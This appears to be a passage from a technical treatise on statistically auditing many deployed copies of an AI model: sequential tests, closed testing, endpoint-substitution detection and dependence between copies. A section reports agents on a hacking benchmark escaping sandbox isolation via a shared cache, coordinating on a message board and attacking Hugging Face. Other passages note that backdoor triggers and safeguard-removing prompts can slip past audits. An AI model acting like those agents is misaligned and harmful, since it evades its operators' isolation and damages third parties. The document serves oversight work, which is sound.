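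They tested the mixture on ten streams of normally distributed data, in which bad streams had a mean half a standard deviation above normal. The error limit was 5% and all set sizes had equal weight. These are the median numbers of rounds before an alarm:

| Bad streams out of ten | Mixture over all sets | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 37 | alarm in 8% of runs |
| 2 | 24 | 26 | alarm in 16% of runs |
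| 5 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The average also speeds up, even though its long-run growth rate is D in every row. With ten bad streams, the luckiest one reaches a high value sooner, which the long-run rate does not reflect.

The long-run rate also does not account for how little of the stake may be on the right set. If ten of 20 copies are bad, equal weights put 1/20 of the stake on sets of ten, split among 184,756 sets. The bet on the right set therefore starts 15.1 behind in log evidence and needs about 107 rounds to catch up, while the first-order formula predicts a total delay of 33 rounds. Bets on nearly right sets also contribute, so the alarm comes sooner than it would from this bet alone, but later than the formula predicts.

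The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of merge. Dubey and Huo's default weights favour small sets, and on the three-copy record above they give about 71, which is too low to raise an alarm. In another simulation with ten streams, the default weights were ten rounds faster than equal weights when one stream was bad, but five rounds slower when all ten were bad.

### From "some copy" to "this copy"

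Dubey and Huo use *closed testing*, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, to turn fleet-wide evidence into verdicts on individual copies. For every subset of the fleet, the auditor tests the hypothesis that all the copies in it are good, using the full 1% error limit for each test. The auditor flags a copy after rejecting this hypothesis for every subset that contains that copy.

The auditor doesn't have to divide the 1% among the subsets. Let G be the set of all good copies. G is one of the subsets, so the auditor can flag a copy in G only by rejecting the hypothesis that every copy in G is good. That hypothesis is true, and its test has at most a 1% chance of ever rejecting it, so the chance of ever flagging any good copy is also at most 1%. If the auditor tests each subset by comparing its largest ratio with 100 times the number of copies in it, closed testing gives the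 alarm side of Holm's procedure.

In the three-copy example with equal weights, the evidence is 123 for the whole fleet, 415 for the first two copies together, 40 for copy 1 alone, and 20 for copy 2 alone. The auditor can report that at least one of the first two copies is bad, but can't yet flag either. If copy 1 then fails once more, the evidence for copy 1 alone rises to 400, and the evidence for copies 1 and 3 together rises to 120. The auditor has now rejected the hypothesis for all four subsets that contain copy 1, and so flags copy 1.

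Separate tests with Bonferroni thresholds would have flagged copy 1 at a ratio of 300. Closed testing needed a ratio of about 333 here, because half the stake on copies 1 and 3 is bet on both being bad, which is wrong. When few copies are bad, betting on larger sets can therefore delay flagging each one.

A fleet of 20 has over a million subsets, but the auditor doesn't need to check them all. A subset's evidence rises with each member's ratio, so the hardest subset of each size to reject contains the copy in question and the other copies with the lowest ratios. Checking only these subsets takes 20 calculations per copy. This shortcut can delay a flag, but it keeps the error guarantee.

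### Lower thresholds for an audit with a deadline

The threshold of 100 limits false alarms even if the audit never ends. Dubey and Huo lower it for an audit with a fixed maximum of N observations per stream. They look for the lowest threshold that keeps the probability of a false alarm within N rounds at or below α when every stream in the subset is exactly at the tolerable rate. For yes/no data, a computer can calculate this probability exactly. Much of the gain comes from overshoot, as it did for the single copy.

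A lower threshold is valid only under the sampling plan used to calculate it. Dubey and Huo give an example with two streams and an error limit of 10%. With six observations from each stream, the chance of a false alarm is 9.96%. If one stream stops after its first observation while the other continues, the chance rises to 10.16%. When a good stream looks bad by chance, further sampling would normally weaken the false evidence, but the evidence remains if sampling stops. In a fleet whose operators may retire copies during the audit, the auditor should either calculate the threshold for each likely pattern of retirements or keep it at 100.

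Dubey and Huo apply the method to basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases at once and so resemble a fleet audit with yes/no outcomes. Their main design has ten groups of up to 31 patients and distinguishes a response rate of 5% from one of 25%, with an error limit (α) of 5%. Two other designs have five groups. The calculated thresholds were 40% to 52% below 1/α. With a threshold of 1/α, the tests' error rates would have been only a third to two fifths of the limit.

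Across 41 simulated scenarios, the method reduced the average number of patients observed before the first correct finding by a median of 31%, compared with Bonferroni tests at planned interim analyses. Pooling doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the new method also benefited from continuous monitoring and lower thresholds. In the main design, the Bonferroni tests ran only after 10, 20 and 31 patients per group.

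### Replays with language models and advertising data

In an example with language models, Dubey and Huo replayed recorded answers to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion. They divided the questions into ten topics and tested on which topics a larger model was more accurate than a smaller one. They made one comparison between two sizes of GPT-Neo and another between two sizes of GPT-2, all small models from 2021 or earlier. Each round added one question per topic, up to 161, and the error limit was 5%. They couldn't calculate lower thresholds for these data, so they used 1/α = 20.

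| | GPT-Neo pair | GPT-2 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the larger model | 22.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Larger model better on at least one topic | round 33 | round 73 |
| First topic identified | round 42 | round 97 |
| Last topic identified | round 73 (all ten) | round 141 (nine of ten) |

Across 2,000 reshufflings of the questions, the mixture needed 42% fewer questions than the average to reach the general claim for the GPT-Neo pair, and 36% fewer for the GPT-2 pair. The plain product reached it even sooner, in rounds 8 and 14, because the larger model was ahead on every topic in the sample. Separate Bonferroni tests identified only four of the ten topics for the GPT-2 pair.

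A replay of advertising data had the opposite pattern, with one of ten user groups accounting for 74% of the total effect on website visits. The product never raised an alarm. The mixture with default weights, the average and Bonferroni all identified the group in the same round, after 34,410 user pairs. The mixture with equal weights was the first to detect that some group had responded, but it needed 109,900 pairs to identify which one.

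### Why other copies can't speed up a verdict on one copy

Some gap between detecting a problem and locating it is unavoidable. Dubey and Huo prove that no procedure with a familywise error limit of α is more likely to flag a particular bad copy by a given deadline than the best test of that copy's own stream with the same error limit and deadline.

The proof compares two fleets, as the proof of the earlier lower bound for separate verdicts did. Copy 7 is bad in the first fleet and good in the second, and every other copy is the same in both. The procedure must also limit false alarms in the second fleet, so it has at most probability α of flagging copy 7 there. If the records are independent, the other 19 give no information about copy 7. The fleet-wide procedure is therefore a randomized test of copy 7's stream, and it can't do better than the best such test.

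Data from the other copies can reduce the penalty for testing many copies at once. In the running example, this penalty adds about 210 sessions for a copy at the unacceptable rate. Closed testing can avoid most of it if nearly all the copies are bad, because evidence then accumulates quickly in every subset of two or more copies. In a simulation with 12 bad streams, the average time to flag a stream was 29.5 observations with closed testing and 46.0 with Bonferroni. If few copies are bad, much of the penalty remains, because the auditor also has to reject subsets in which all the other members are good.

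This limit is consistent with the savings that Xing and colleagues found for two shared but unknown means. In their example, sharing raised the information rate to 0.417 per round, still below the 0.5 that each stream would have supplied on its own if the auditor had known both means from the start. The other streams help the auditor learn the means, but they don't raise the rate above what one stream can supply once the auditor knows them.

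The pooled test goes beyond the limit. With it, the auditor can condemn the whole fleet, including copy 7, after only about 20 sessions from copy 7. This is possible because the proof of the limit depends on a fleet in which copy 7 is good and the others are bad. If all copies share one parameter, no such fleet can exist, so every other copy's failures count as evidence about copy 7. If the copies don't share one parameter and copy 7 is the only good one, the auditor will condemn it for the failures of the other 19.

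## How can the auditor check that the copies behave alike?

The pooled test assumes that all the copies fail at the same rate, but it uses too few sessions from each copy for the auditor to check this. The auditor has to look for evidence instead in the deployment records or in features of the copies' outputs that are more common than failures.

### Why nominally identical copies differ

Providers can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation). Different chips, and the compilers that translate code for them, can handle the same calculation differently. A gateway, which passes requests on to several models, may send some of them to a cheaper model than the customer asked for. Operators may also train their copy further (fine-tuning), rewrite its system prompt or change what it remembers.

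Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults of this kind degraded Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

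About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

Two more faults began in late August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. A code change also exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable next word. The bug depended on things like how many requests the chip was processing together and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

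Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A pooled audit could easily have missed it too. Suppose misrouted sessions failed 1% of the time and all others 0.1%. Even in the worst hour, the average failure rate would have been 0.24%, and the pooled test would pass a fleet with that average about 90% of the time. An auditor who sampled only through Google's cloud would have seen almost no misrouted requests.

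Copies can also diverge when the servers work perfectly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in its products:

- a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour
- a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%

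Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. None affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so an auditor who sent test prompts through it would have found nothing wrong.

The auditor should therefore begin by comparing each copy's weights, precision, chips, software version, system prompt and settings. This would reveal a different prompt or reasoning level, but not the compiler bug, because the affected servers were running the software the engineers had intended. The auditor has to compare outputs to find faults like that.

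### Comparing two copies from their outputs

Benchmark scores are a weak way to compare copies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that quantised models can score close to the originals, and that auditors can rarely afford to repeat a benchmark often enough to tell them apart. A slightly low score may also come from an undisclosed temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

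Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to a trusted reference copy and to the copy under test. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the two texts have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the tested sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

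If the two copies have the same output distribution, the expected value is zero. The auditor can find out how large a value chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recalculating the value each time.

With 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model, all supposedly serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

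*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the tested copy. For each prompt, they draw 100 answers from the reference model, score all the answers by how unusual their words are according to that model, and record where the tested copy's answer falls among the 100. If the tested copy is the same as the reference model, every position is equally likely, so the positions over many prompts should be spread evenly. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this test requires access to the reference model's word probabilities, while the similarity test requires only samples.

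The rank test was good at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards. It almost never detected 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models tested, and the similarity test did little better. Neither test found a significant difference when the same model ran on two types of Nvidia chip.

Both tests use a fixed number of prompts. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a betting test that can stop at any time. A scoring program gives each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. For each prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by

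(1 + φ(baseline's score) − φ(tested model's score)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier results to tell the two models' scores apart. The auditor chooses the tolerance ε, the largest difference in behaviour that should not count as a change. If the true difference is within ε, the top line averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The bet is therefore fair or unfavourable, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms.

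With no tolerance, the test detected even the most subtly altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs with 2,000 samples. Richter and colleagues had removed the model's safety training, which shifted toxicity scores across many prompts. Rare failures provide much less evidence. If one copy fails in 1% of sessions and another in 0.1%, the best possible fixed bet of this form gains only 0.0043 per pair of sessions, so it would take about 1,070 pairs to reach the threshold of 100.

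### IRIS and the size of the audit

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which identifies models by the patterns in their attempts to produce random output. The auditor asks for, say, 16 random binary digits. These patterns differ between models, so a classifier can learn to recognise a model from the digits alone. The classifier scores each answer by how atypical it is of the reference model.

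IRIS fixes its query budget before contacting the suspect endpoint. To plan for a complete substitution, it runs a small pilot on known models and measures how often a batch of genuine answers looks at least as suspicious as a batch from a substitute. This error rate shrinks roughly as e^(a − Im), where m is the number of queries in a batch and the pilot supplies estimates of a and I. To reduce it to δ, the auditor needs about (a + log(1/δ))/I queries. IRIS uses cautious estimates of a and I because small pilots tend to underestimate how many queries are needed.

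*Dilution*, where only a fraction ε of requests goes to a substitute model, is harder to detect. IRIS calls an answer a "tell" if its score exceeds a threshold that the reference model rarely reaches. If a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance that m queries produce no tells from the substitute is (1 − εq)^m. To keep that chance to 5%, the auditor needs about 3/(εq) queries.

In one experiment, the substitute was a 4-bit version of a small 16-bit model and q was 0.37, which gives 82 queries for a dilution of 10%. That figure accounts for missed substitutions but not for false alarms. About 3% of the 16-bit model's own answers were also tells, so an auditor who raised the alarm at the first tell would wrongly accuse more than 90% of honest endpoints. Comparing the number of tells with the number expected from an honest endpoint solves this, but takes around 400 queries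 to keep error rates within 5%.

Halving the diverted share doubles the number of queries needed if genuine answers almost never produce tells, and roughly quadruples it if they produce tells more often. In a comparison of 17 commercial models, typical pairs needed about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries when the diverted share was 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. These figures describe how well the scores separated honest from diluted batches, without a false alarm rate fixed in advance. Certifying a 5% limit on the false alarm rate takes at least 3,000 reference answers for an audit of 50 queries.

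Zhang and colleagues also ran a more practical 80-query test on the 218 of 272 model pairs that had passed a preliminary check for being different enough.

| Share of requests diverted | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| none | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

Anthropic's routing error would have been hard to find this way. It sent between 0.8% and 16% of requests to the wrong servers, which ran the same model in a different configuration.

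The planned budgets were also often too small. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% dilution, IRIS planned 112 queries on average, but the actual chance of detection averaged 73%. Fewer than one pair in five reached the 90% target. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small calibration samples, about 33 answers per pair.

They also tried two sequential tests, a betting test and a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), on the 30% dilution, with a false alarm limit of 5% and a maximum of 200 queries. The betting test took about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect a more distinct model. It caught both in over 99% of runs. Its false alarm rate was 0.45%, compared with 2.35% for the SPRT.

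When the diverted requests went to the same model at a slightly different temperature, the betting test raised an alarm in only about 1% of runs and remained undecided after 200 queries in the rest. Wald's lower bound implies that an SPRT would also need many queries, because each answer provides almost no evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat such an audit as inconclusive.

### Showing that a difference is small

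A test for differences starts from the null hypothesis that the copies are the same and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. Suppose an auditor reads 100 sessions from each of two copies, one with a failure rate of 0.1% and the other with 1%. With a standard test at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test), the result is significant only if one copy has at least six more failures than the other. The chance of that is below one in a thousand, so the auditor would almost always report "no significant difference" even though the failure rates differ tenfold.

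An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The auditor chooses a margin Δ, and the null hypothesis is that the rates differ by Δ or more. Rejecting it supports the claim that the difference is smaller than Δ, with a limited chance of error. A common method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first copy is worse by at least Δ and the other to rule out that the second is. With too little data the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample no longer favours concluding that the copies behave alike.

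If the auditor pools results across copies, the margin Δ has to be small enough to limit the worst copy's rate. When all the rates lie within Δ of each other, the worst is less than Δ above the fleet's average. To conclude that every copy's rate is below 1%, the auditor could show that the average is below 0.5% and that no two copies differ by 0.5 percentage points or more.

This takes many sessions when failures are rare. If two copies' failure rates differ by 0.5 percentage points, one of them has a failure rate of at least 0.5%. The probability that this copy completes n sessions without a failure could be as high as 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 1% only at n = 919. The auditor therefore needs at least 919 sessions from each copy, and more if any of them fail. Separate tests with Bonferroni boundaries can clear a copy after 840 sessions, so an auditor who uses failure records to justify pooling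 saves no sessions by pooling.

The margin can also be hard to justify. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) proposes that analysts report the smallest margin their data support. For example, if two copies each complete 300 sessions without a failure, the auditor could say with 99% confidence that their failure rates differ by less than about 1.5 percentage points. Readers can then judge whether that limit is tight enough for their needs.

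Critics object that such a margin passes its own test by construction. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is more useful for making decisions than a yes or no at an arbitrary margin. The auditor has to fix the 99% confidence level in advance, because trying several levels and picking the most convenient result loses the ordinary guarantee. Koobs and Koning use e-values, the single-sample counterpart of e-processes, to build a version that lets the auditor choose the level after seeing the results, with a guarantee that the actual error rate divided by the claimed one averages at most 1. They also develop a sequential form that allows the auditor to stop at any time.

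### Similar outputs and similar failure rates

Comparing the copies' outputs yields evidence faster than counting failures, because every answer adds some evidence. But the audit is about failure rates, and two copies can give different outputs yet fail equally often.

In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the similarity test flagged an endpoint every time because its answers lacked a leading space. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39) between differences in output and differences in accuracy on programming problems. In one pair with large output differences, both copies almost always failed the problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

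Differences in output are also very common. Zhang and colleagues compared providers that served the same open models and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, including some that advertised the same numerical precision. An auditor who refused to pool copies with any detectable difference could rarely pool copies from different providers.

The auditor can make the comparison more relevant by comparing the judge's verdicts instead of text similarity, an option Gao and colleagues describe for tasks with an automatic checker. The test then detects only differences in failure rates, but the auditor again has to wait for rare failures to occur.

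Similar outputs don't guarantee similar failure rates either. If two copies gave every answer with the same probability in all the sessions they handle, their failure rates would be equal, but a sample can only show that the distributions are close. A difference in 0.9% of sessions is enough to separate a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. If the extra failures are the only difference, the auditor needs about 510 sessions for a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them, which is about as many as Wald's test needs to clear a copy.

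The test prompts may also leave out the situations in which a copy fails. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary software bugs can also appear only under certain conditions. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a comparison based on fresh, single-question prompts would have missed it however many prompts the auditor used.

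## What goes wrong when the copies' records are not independent?

The pooled test assumes that all copies have the same failure rate and that sessions are independent. Independence means that, once the rate is fixed, knowing how one session turned out doesn't change the probability that another will fail. Copies with the same failure rate can still violate this assumption, for example if they all receive the same difficult task on the same morning.

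### A shared failure rate is not dependence

The two assumptions are easy to confuse, because copies with a common rate look correlated to anyone who doesn't know the rate. Suppose an auditor thinks every copy has the same failure rate, equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% of sessions. The auditor's probability that copy 2 fails its next session is then 0.55%. If copy 1 fails a session, the odds become ten to one in favour of the higher rate, and the probability for copy 2 rises to 0.92%.

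Copy 1's failure gave the auditor information about the rate the copies share, but had no effect on copy 2. An auditor who already knew that the rate was 1% would have put copy 2's chance of failure at 1% before and after copy 1 failed. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning that given the rate p, the chance that both copies fail is p × p. The earlier sections calculated every error limit at a fixed rate, so this kind of correlation needs no correction.

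With real dependence, the chance that both copies fail differs from p × p even when p is known. The same cause can sometimes count as either real dependence or uncertainty about p. In an example from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a hidden coin toss decides whether all sessions in an audit succeed or all fail. Over many tosses, each session succeeds half the time. A betting test with a 5% error limit should therefore conclude that the success rate is above 50% in at most 5% of audits, but it does so in half of them.

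Within one audit, the coin toss that all the copies share has already happened, so the success rate really is 100% or 0%. The test goes wrong only if the claim is about the average over many tosses. Similarly, if a search tool is faulty throughout a week-long audit, the fault is part of p when the claim is about that week. But if the claim is about the whole year, the fault is a shared shock, and the week's hundreds of failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds of independent ones.

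### Sessions that fail together

Shared tasks are probably the most common source of dependence in an audit, because the natural way to compare copies is to give them all the same test. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used the intraclass correlation to measure how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a question, usually 64 times. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions, and also the correlation between two runs of the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents.

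Agents fail these questions often, but rare failures can be just as correlated. In the invented example from the first section, advanced chemistry makes up 2% of sessions, and the model fails half of those and no others. If two copies were given the same session, their failures would have a correlation of about 0.5, even though each copy fails only 1% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail together when both run the same model, Mistral Small. They ran 6,000 retail and finance missions in which the first agent handed its work to the second, and scored both agents with ordinary code instead of an AI judge. The first agent failed 39.4% of missions and the second 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The correlation was 0.92, so for estimating the average failure rate, the two results from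 a mission give about as much information as 1.04 independent results.

Some of this association could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But failures were also strongly associated in designs where the agents received each mission separately and never saw one another's work. Replacing the second agent with a model from a different company weakened the association but left a correlation of 0.82, so much of the dependence seems to come from the missions rather than from shared weights. The experiment also used a setting that makes a model's answers less random, which probably made two instances of the same model more alike than in ordinary use.

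Results on *different* missions were close to independent, even for the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined each agent's failures in the order they occurred. The largest correlation between consecutive missions was 0.055, and dependence along the sequence increased the variance by at most 15%.

Shared users, tools and judges can also make sessions dependent. One user may send the same awkward request to ten copies, and a search tool that goes down for an hour can spoil every session that needs it. A judge that misreads one kind of transcript will probably misread it for every copy. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes investigators who found that the model reading transcripts for them often adopted the reviewed agent's perspective uncritically.

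### Copies that communicate

Those investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and studied agents that had become dependent by talking to each other. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same package repository, and some noticed traces of other agents in its cache. One of them used the cache to set up a message board.

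About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

An auditor who scored each participant as one failure would count about 700 failures, but these would not be independent evidence of how often the model attacks outside systems. One agent found working credentials and later a way to extract data, and hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing after the method was posted on the board. The 90% figure is also not an estimate of the model's failure rate. The agents on the board were a small, self-selected part of those launched, and many had gone looking for ways to cheat because their assigned task was impossible.

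When agents communicate, one agent's failure can also help another succeed. Agents with the same task formed teams, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Failures can therefore be negatively dependent, so an auditor can't assume that communication always makes them cluster.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but a service they all used connected them. An auditor who compares the copies' weights and prompts, as the previous section recommended, may therefore also want to list every cache, repository and memory that more than one copy can write to.

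### What correlation does to the error rates

Suppose m copies all run the same task. Each result has variance v, and each pair of results has correlation ρ. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation. With 20 copies and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. For copies that fail at the tolerable rate, this correlation means that when one copy fails a task, each of the others has about a 5% chance of failing it too, instead of 0.1%.

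To see what this does to false alarms, treat the score as a sum of normally distributed steps. Dey and Bhandari (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures under Dependence*, give the alarm boundary of Wald's test for normal data. It is proportional to the variance multiplied by |log α|. If the true variance is 1.95 times what the auditor assumed, the boundary for a 1% limit is really the boundary for a weaker limit α′, where

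1.95 × |log α′| = |log 0.01|, so α′ = 0.01^(1/1.95) = 9.4%.

That figure is for a test that can only raise an alarm. For Wald's full test, which can also clear the fleet, the same approximation gives 8.7%. Both false alarm rates are about 9% instead of the nominal 1%. A test with a fixed sample size would be less affected, at 4.8%.

The normal approximation works well when the score moves in many small steps, but rare failures move it in a few large ones. A sound fleet in the running example averages less than one failure per audit, and a single task that three copies fail can raise the alarm. The false alarm rate therefore depends on how failures cluster, which the correlation doesn't fully determine. If a correlation of 0.05 came entirely from rare tasks that all 20 copies fail, the false alarm rate would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

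A more realistic assumption is that tasks vary gradually in difficulty. In the next table, each task has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and the auditor updates the score after all 20 copies have run a task. The last two columns give the pooled test's error rates, calculated without the normal approximation.

| Correlation within a task | Variance inflation | Normal approximation, either error | False alarms | Misses |
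|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 34% | 6% | 34% |
| 1 | 20 | 44% | 2.6% | 77% |

The approximation overstates the false alarms at every correlation above zero. When failures are rare, the main danger of sharing tasks is that the auditor clears a fleet that should have failed. With a correlation of 1, the copies either all fail a task or all pass it, so the 520 clean sessions that clear the fleet amount to only 26 separate results. A fleet that fails 1% of tasks has a 77% chance of passing all 26. At 0.3, the lowest correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, the pooled test would still pass about a third of bad fleets.

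### Which procedures keep their guarantees

As an earlier section explained, dependence *between* copies does not invalidate the familywise error bounds of the Bonferroni correction or of Bartroff and Song's sequential Holm procedure. Auditors can therefore give every copy the same list of tasks without losing error control, provided that the tasks in the list are independent of one another.

Correcting for the number of copies doesn't fix dependence *within* one copy's record. If copy 3 receives the same task ten times, or carries a bad note in its memory from one session to the next, its own test no longer keeps the false-alarm rate within the set limit.

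Averaging the copies' e-processes also tolerates dependence between copies, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the quantities are correlated. But Choe and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that if the auditor can stop at any time, each e-process must also remain valid when the decision to stop uses all the data the auditor has seen, not just the data that went into that e-process.

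Choe and Ramdas give a counterexample that tests whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random. One of its e-processes uses only certain summaries of the sequence, and is valid if the decision to stop depends on those summaries alone. They instead stopped it as soon as the raw data showed five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 random sequences, its average value at that point was 1.39, above the limit of 1 for a valid e-process.

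The same thing could happen in a fleet if copy 6 always received each task an hour before copy 7, because copy 6's failures would then help predict copy 7's. A bet on copy 7 that is fair given copy 7's record alone would be favourable to someone who had watched copy 6. To prevent this, the auditor can give a task to all copies in the same round, use a fresh task for the next round, and decide whether to stop only between rounds. Choe and Ramdas also provide a general fix, which shrinks the highest value an e-process has reached to make it valid for the larger set of data but loses some of the evidence.

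Separate tests don't have this problem. Whether copy 7's likelihood ratio ever reaches its threshold depends only on copy 7's record, so the probability that it does is the same no matter what else the auditor has been watching.

Multiplying evidence across copies is much more sensitive to dependence. Suppose two copies at the tolerable rate run the same task with a correlation of 0.05. The product of their likelihood ratios then grows by an average factor of 1.004 per task, whereas its expected value would stay at 1 if the copies were independent. Ville's inequality therefore no longer applies, and after 100 tasks the expected value is about 1.5. With 20 copies the excess is far larger.

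| Procedure | Links between copies | Links within one copy's record |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm, maximum | limits hold | limits can fail |
| Average of e-processes | limits hold if each bet stays fair given every copy's results | limits can fail |
| Product, balanced mixture, mixture over all sets | limits can fail | limits can fail |
| Pooled test, shared-value test | limits can fail | limits can fail |

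The two mixtures are in the third row because part of their stake is on products. The shared-value test of Xing and colleagues is in the last row because it multiplies likelihoods across copies. So all the procedures that save the most sessions depend on the copies being independent.

Products remain valid without independence if each bet is fair given all the results before it. Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on this in a betting test of whether a system of agents is reliable enough. Their null hypothesis is that, whatever has happened so far, the next mission's chance of success is at most some threshold. They conclude that the test needs no independence assumption. In their simulations, the false alarm rate never exceeded 4.7%, against a limit of 5%. But the simulated missions were independent, so these results check the software and not how the test performs under dependence.

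An auditor of failures would test the matching hypothesis that the next session's chance of failure never exceeds 0.1%. A fleet with shared tasks violates this hypothesis even if its average failure rate is exactly 0.1%, because after one copy fails a task, the next copy to attempt it has a 5% chance of failing. The test can then correctly reject the hypothesis even though the fleet's failure rate is not too high.

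### Tests that model the dependence

An auditor can build dependence into the test instead of tolerating it. Dey and Bhandari do this for normally distributed streams in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each observation is the sum of a part specific to its stream, with variance 1 − ρ, and a disturbance that affects all streams equally. Subtracting one stream from another removes the disturbance.

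If the auditor knows exactly how many streams are signals, the gap rule can use this, because it depends only on differences between streams. The gap it requires shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ. When the signals have mean μ and the other streams have mean zero, the expected number of observations per stream is, to first order,

(1 − ρ) × |log α| / μ².

Dey and Bhandari simulated 20 streams, three of them signals with a mean of 0.5. With a 1% error limit, the formula gives about 17 observations at a correlation of 0.1 and about two at 0.9. The simulations needed more observations than the formula gives, but the number also fell as the correlation rose. When the mean and correlation are unknown, estimating them from the data doesn't change the first-order result.

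Correlation helps here because comparing streams cancels their common disturbance. It hurt the pooled test because adding the streams accumulates that disturbance. The benefit is limited to comparisons. The rule requires at least one stream to be a signal and at least one not to be, and if all 20 copies are equally bad, comparing them can't reveal the problem.

McNemar's test is a similar method for yes/no results, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it for comparing two agents on the same questions. It counts only the questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong. Shared tasks are therefore good for finding an odd copy or checking that copies behave alike, but bad for judging the whole fleet from pooled results.

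Chaudhuri and Fellouris (2022), in *Joint Sequential Detection and Isolation for Dependent Data Streams*, cover a much wider range of cases, with dependence both between streams and over time. They separate two tasks that familywise limits combine: detecting that something is wrong, and identifying where. The auditor sets four error limits:

- a false alarm, which is flagging some stream when there are no signals
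- a missed detection, which is flagging nothing when there is a signal
- a false positive, which is flagging a wrong stream when there are signals elsewhere
- a false negative, which is missing one signal while flagging some other stream

An auditor could then limit the chance of halting a sound fleet's rollout to 0.1% and accept a 5% chance of wrongly naming a copy in a fleet that does have a problem. The tests achieve the smallest possible expected sample size to first order. They are easy to run when the streams are independent, but not always when the streams are dependent, so Chaudhuri and Fellouris also study simpler tests and how much efficiency these lose.

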